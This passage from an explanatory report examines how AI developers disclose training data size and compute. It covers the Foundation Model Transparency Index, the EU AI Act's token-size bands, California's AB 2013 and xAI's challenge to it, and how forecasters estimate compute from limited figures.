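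The fall in the overall mean is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the index for 2025. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. Participation also fell, with only 7 of the 23 companies contacted submitting reports. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public sources. These scored about half as high as the companies' own reports, partly because a company can release new information in its own report. Some of the decline is surely real, since Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all withdrew information they had previously disclosed, but the 17-point drop reflects changes in both company behaviour and measurement. These changes in measurement affect the data size question less, because its standard hardly changed and companies could earn the point without submitting a report, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did.

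The index has had critics since it launched. That month, Nathan Lambert (2023) recalled in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the computer scientist Jitendra Malik had likened the Stanford center's first paper to "floating castles in the sky", and thought the criticism still seemed warranted. Lambert later reviewed the new questions for the 2025 edition.

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the index. They score each item yes or no, and in the first two editions they usually gave the point to a company that had only partly earned it. They leave out nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publish far more about their data than most companies do. Stanford's center also has partnerships with Google and IBM, though the researchers say these did not affect the scores.

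The index's most serious limitation for data size is that it scores only one model per company. Since 2024, participating companies have helped choose that model, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a company could pick its most transparent one. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points in 2024, when its flagship was an open-weight model, to zero in 2025, when its flagship was closed. Google's zero for data size reflects Gemini, but Google did publish a token count for its open-weight model Gemma 2, so the score doesn't show that Google's disclosure varies by model.

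The index also began too late to record the main change, which was that OpenAI and Google stopped publishing token counts for their flagship models. Its first edition appeared seven months after the GPT-4 report and five months after the announcement of PaLM 2, when both companies had already stopped. Their disclosure declined between 2020 and 2023. From then until the end of 2025, the share of developers that disclosed a data size was low but roughly steady.

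A steady share of companies disclosing data size does not help forecasters much, because a trend line for frontier training depends far more on the few largest models than on models such as IBM's Granite and Writer's Palmyra. IBM and Writer report their data size, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which build many of the largest models, all withheld theirs. Wan and colleagues observe a similar pattern for compute, where the developers of the models with the highest estimated training compute disclose the least about it.

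## Size bands required by law and estimates by outsiders, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI published ranges for the training data size of newer models, because European law requires it. California has a similar law, which xAI is challenging in court. The ranges are so wide that forecasters still depend mostly on indirect estimates of compute, and they lack even those estimates for most of the newest leading models.

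### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The developer must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) offers three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have their own bands.

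The Commission calls these ranges "very broad". It chose them to protect trade secrets, and for the same reason it doesn't require the exact mix of sources. It designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, who gain little from a precise total.

The band describes the data after filtering and before training, so it is closer to dataset size than to D. The total covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and combines human and synthetic text. Developers may leave out "dynamic datasets", meaning ones that keep changing.

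The duty to publish summaries took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Regulators can get much better numbers than the public can. The AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes the number of data points, the number of parameters and the training compute. Developers must give it to the AI Office on request, and the Office must keep it confidential. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published alongside the template, includes a standard form for this documentation. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the public summary is mandatory.

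### What developers filed

Few developers met the original deadline. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that, more than six months after the template appeared, no major provider had published a summary. The law required Google to publish one for Gemini 3 Pro by the day the model was released on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI dated its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the last three days of July. The threat of fines probably explains this timing better than a new commitment to openness does.

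Newer models have had summaries since release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day the model was released, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before release. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 filings from nine developers and found six in the top size band, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The table combines some of these filings with later ones.

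| Developer | Model | Text band (tokens) | More precise figure in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | More than 10 trillion | None |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 trillion | None |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark | More than 10 trillion | None |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | More than 10 trillion | None |
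| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | More than 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 1 billion to 10 trillion | None |
| Bria | Bria 3.2 | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Up to 19.2 billion |

SmolLM3-3B has only 3 billion parameters but falls in the same size band as some of the most capable models. The template also lets developers give a specific figure. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), a public research effort, ticked the top band and wrote "17 trillion tokens" in the space for other units. Meta gave no such figure for Muse Spark, although it had published token counts for Llama 2 and Llama 4.

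When a developer modifies an existing model, the summary has to cover only the data used for the modification, so a middle band may understate the total. NVIDIA ticked the middle band for Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL, which it developed from an existing model that may have been trained on far more text. OpenAI's summary, by contrast, applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so outsiders can't tell from it how much data a later version added.

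Developers were even vaguer about sources. The template requires a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text collected, but OpenAI named only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

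By December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab believed should have one but didn't. Those 46 include recent models from IBM and Writer, which both earned the data size point in the 2025 Transparency Index. The lab calls its list preliminary, and at least one entry is debatable. The lab counts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, while Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers that model.

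The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than thirty providers and that some concerned missing training summaries. Better compliance would produce more summaries, but a developer only needs to tick the correct band to meet the size requirement.

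### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics a developer must cover, including the number of data points in the datasets. Developers may give this number as a range and may use estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

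Leading developers have posted little detail about their training data. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, in broad categories such as public material, partner data, user data and synthetic data, and xAI also lists broad categories. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly broad. A summary that combines several generations of models is almost useless for calculating the training compute of any one of them, whatever size range it gives.

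xAI is trying to overturn the law in *xAI v. Bonta*. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the constitutional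 questions open.

xAI's argument about trade secrets is much stronger for sources than for size. It told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A range doesn't show them that, and xAI has already published one in Europe for Grok 4.5.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Will Orr argues that more detail would not solve the main problem, because knowing what a dataset contains doesn't explain why the developer chose that data or how anyone could contest the choice. This is a good objection if the aim is to hold developers accountable for their data. It matters little for forecasting, where knowing the dataset's size would help a great deal even without an explanation.

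### What a forecaster can do with a band

Suppose a developer files the top band for a dense model with 100 billion parameters, and the model processed each token exactly once. D is then at least 10 trillion, and 6ND gives a minimum:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The size band has no maximum. If the model had processed 100 trillion tokens, the true figure would be 6 × 10²⁵, a difference that a trend rising fivefold a year would take about 17 months to cover. The analyst lifearchitect (2025) guessed 100 trillion tokens for Gemini 3 Pro in *The Memo*, using evidence such as its price and Google's supply of chips. Google's filing is as consistent with that guess as it would be with 11 trillion.

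Even the minimum assumes that the developer trained on the whole dataset once. If it repeated data, D would be higher and the minimum would still hold, but if it used only part of the dataset, D would be lower and the minimum could be too high. DeepMind trained Gopher on only about an eighth of its dataset, so using the full dataset in the formula would overestimate compute almost eightfold. The AI Act's disclosure requirement covers content used for training, which should exclude unused text, but a developer could reasonably report a whole dataset even if it trained on only a sample.

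The middle band has both a lower and an upper limit, but the upper is 10,000 times the lower. For the same hypothetical model, the band allows anything from 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range equal to nearly six years of growth on the trend. The index's rule of one significant figure is much stricter, allowing an error equal to only about three months of growth. A band alone doesn't meet that standard, but the figures from Bria and the Swiss AI Initiative do.

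Outsiders usually can't do the calculation for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models because the companies don't publish N. The band is also little help in predicting when developers will run out of human text. Ten trillion tokens is about a thirtieth of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated as the effective stock, so a dataset in the top band could be anything from a small fraction of that stock to more than all of it. The band is mainly useful for ruling out low guesses, such as 5 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra's dataset.

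### Estimating compute without D

Epoch AI can estimate compute without a token count, from the chips used and how long they ran. This works well when a developer reports chip-hours, as Meta did for Llama 2. For closed models, the number of chips often comes from press reports or from what is known about a data centre, and the running time may be a guess.

When the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred compute from benchmark scores, by comparing a model with others whose compute is better known. But better training techniques and cleaner data also raise scores, so a developer that got the same performance from a third of the compute would appear to have used three times as much as it did. These estimates are therefore poor evidence of how much AI progress comes from compute, because they are based on the assumption that higher scores reflect more compute.

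Epoch AI can say more about whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If OpenAI had put that entire half into one training run for 90 days, at 40% of top speed, it would have reached:

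850,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

No single training run is likely to have used close to all of OpenAI's computing capacity, because the company also needs the same chips for experiments and other models. If the largest run used a tenth of that capacity, it would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Company totals therefore set an upper limit, but they don't show how much compute OpenAI used for any particular model.

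These methods mostly produce no estimates for recent frontier models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reviewed a timeline of leading models and found that none had a figure from its developer. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. GPT-4 does have an estimate, though it is uncertain by a factor of 31. Half of the models in the larger database of notable models have no compute figure.

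### The proposal to publish compute

On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data called on AI companies to publish the training compute of their models. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argue that the public needs this number to tell whether progress comes mainly from more compute or from better methods. Chip factories, power supplies and planning rules will limit progress that comes mainly from compute, but progress that comes mainly from better methods could continue quickly without those limits, leaving governments less time to react. The companies already have the figures, so they could publish them immediately.

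For anyone tracking compute trends, a training compute figure would be better than a token count. They wouldn't need the parameter count to calculate compute, or have to choose between active and total parameters for mixture-of-experts models. It would also reveal less. Google has worried that rivals could combine several numbers to work out its methods, but they couldn't tell from compute alone how a developer divided its budget between parameters and tokens.

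That same property limits how forecasters could use it. To use the loss formula, they would also need N or D, and they still wouldn't know how much human text developers had used. Companies would also need to agree on what to include. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but a developer might count only its final run, or leave out failed attempts.

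Related proposals cover how companies divide their compute between uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures, including compute allocation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check such reports, which might separate AI research, safety research and serving customers. These breakdowns would help show whether a company is slowing its research, but a forecaster would still need a particular model's total compute to place it on a trend.

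### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Token counts arguably matter less than in 2020, because developers now do more of their training by methods other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that the developer has collected. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, each attempt receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The developer may collect only the problems, while the model generates most of the tokens.

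A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Take the 100-billion-parameter model from before, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens at a cost of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then collects a million problems of 1,000 tokens each, which adds 1 billion tokens, or 0.01%, to its dataset. The model makes 100 attempts at each problem, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, for a total of 1 trillion generated tokens. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6 more, so this stage costs:

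8 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 13% of the pretraining compute. Ten times as many attempts would take more compute than pretraining, and a forecaster who applied 6ND to the pretraining tokens would get less than half the true total. The dataset would still be the same size. The European template doesn't fix this. Anthropic says its text data includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but a developer could plausibly treat the model's own attempts as a dynamic dataset and leave them out.

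Synthetic data raises a different problem, because it can make a dataset larger without adding any human writing. OpenAI reports that it generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The template requires developers to say whether they used such data and which models produced it, but not how much they used. Training compute figures have a similar gap, since they wouldn't normally include the compute that the older models used to generate the text.

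Pretraining token counts are no longer a reliable way to estimate a model's total compute or likely performance, as the objection says. But the objection is much less convincing as a reason not to publish them. The forecast of when human text will run out depends on how much of it developers use in pretraining, and reinforcement learning doesn't change that. A developer could answer most of the objection by publishing the number of human-written tokens in its dataset, the number of synthetic tokens, and the total compute including reinforcement learning.
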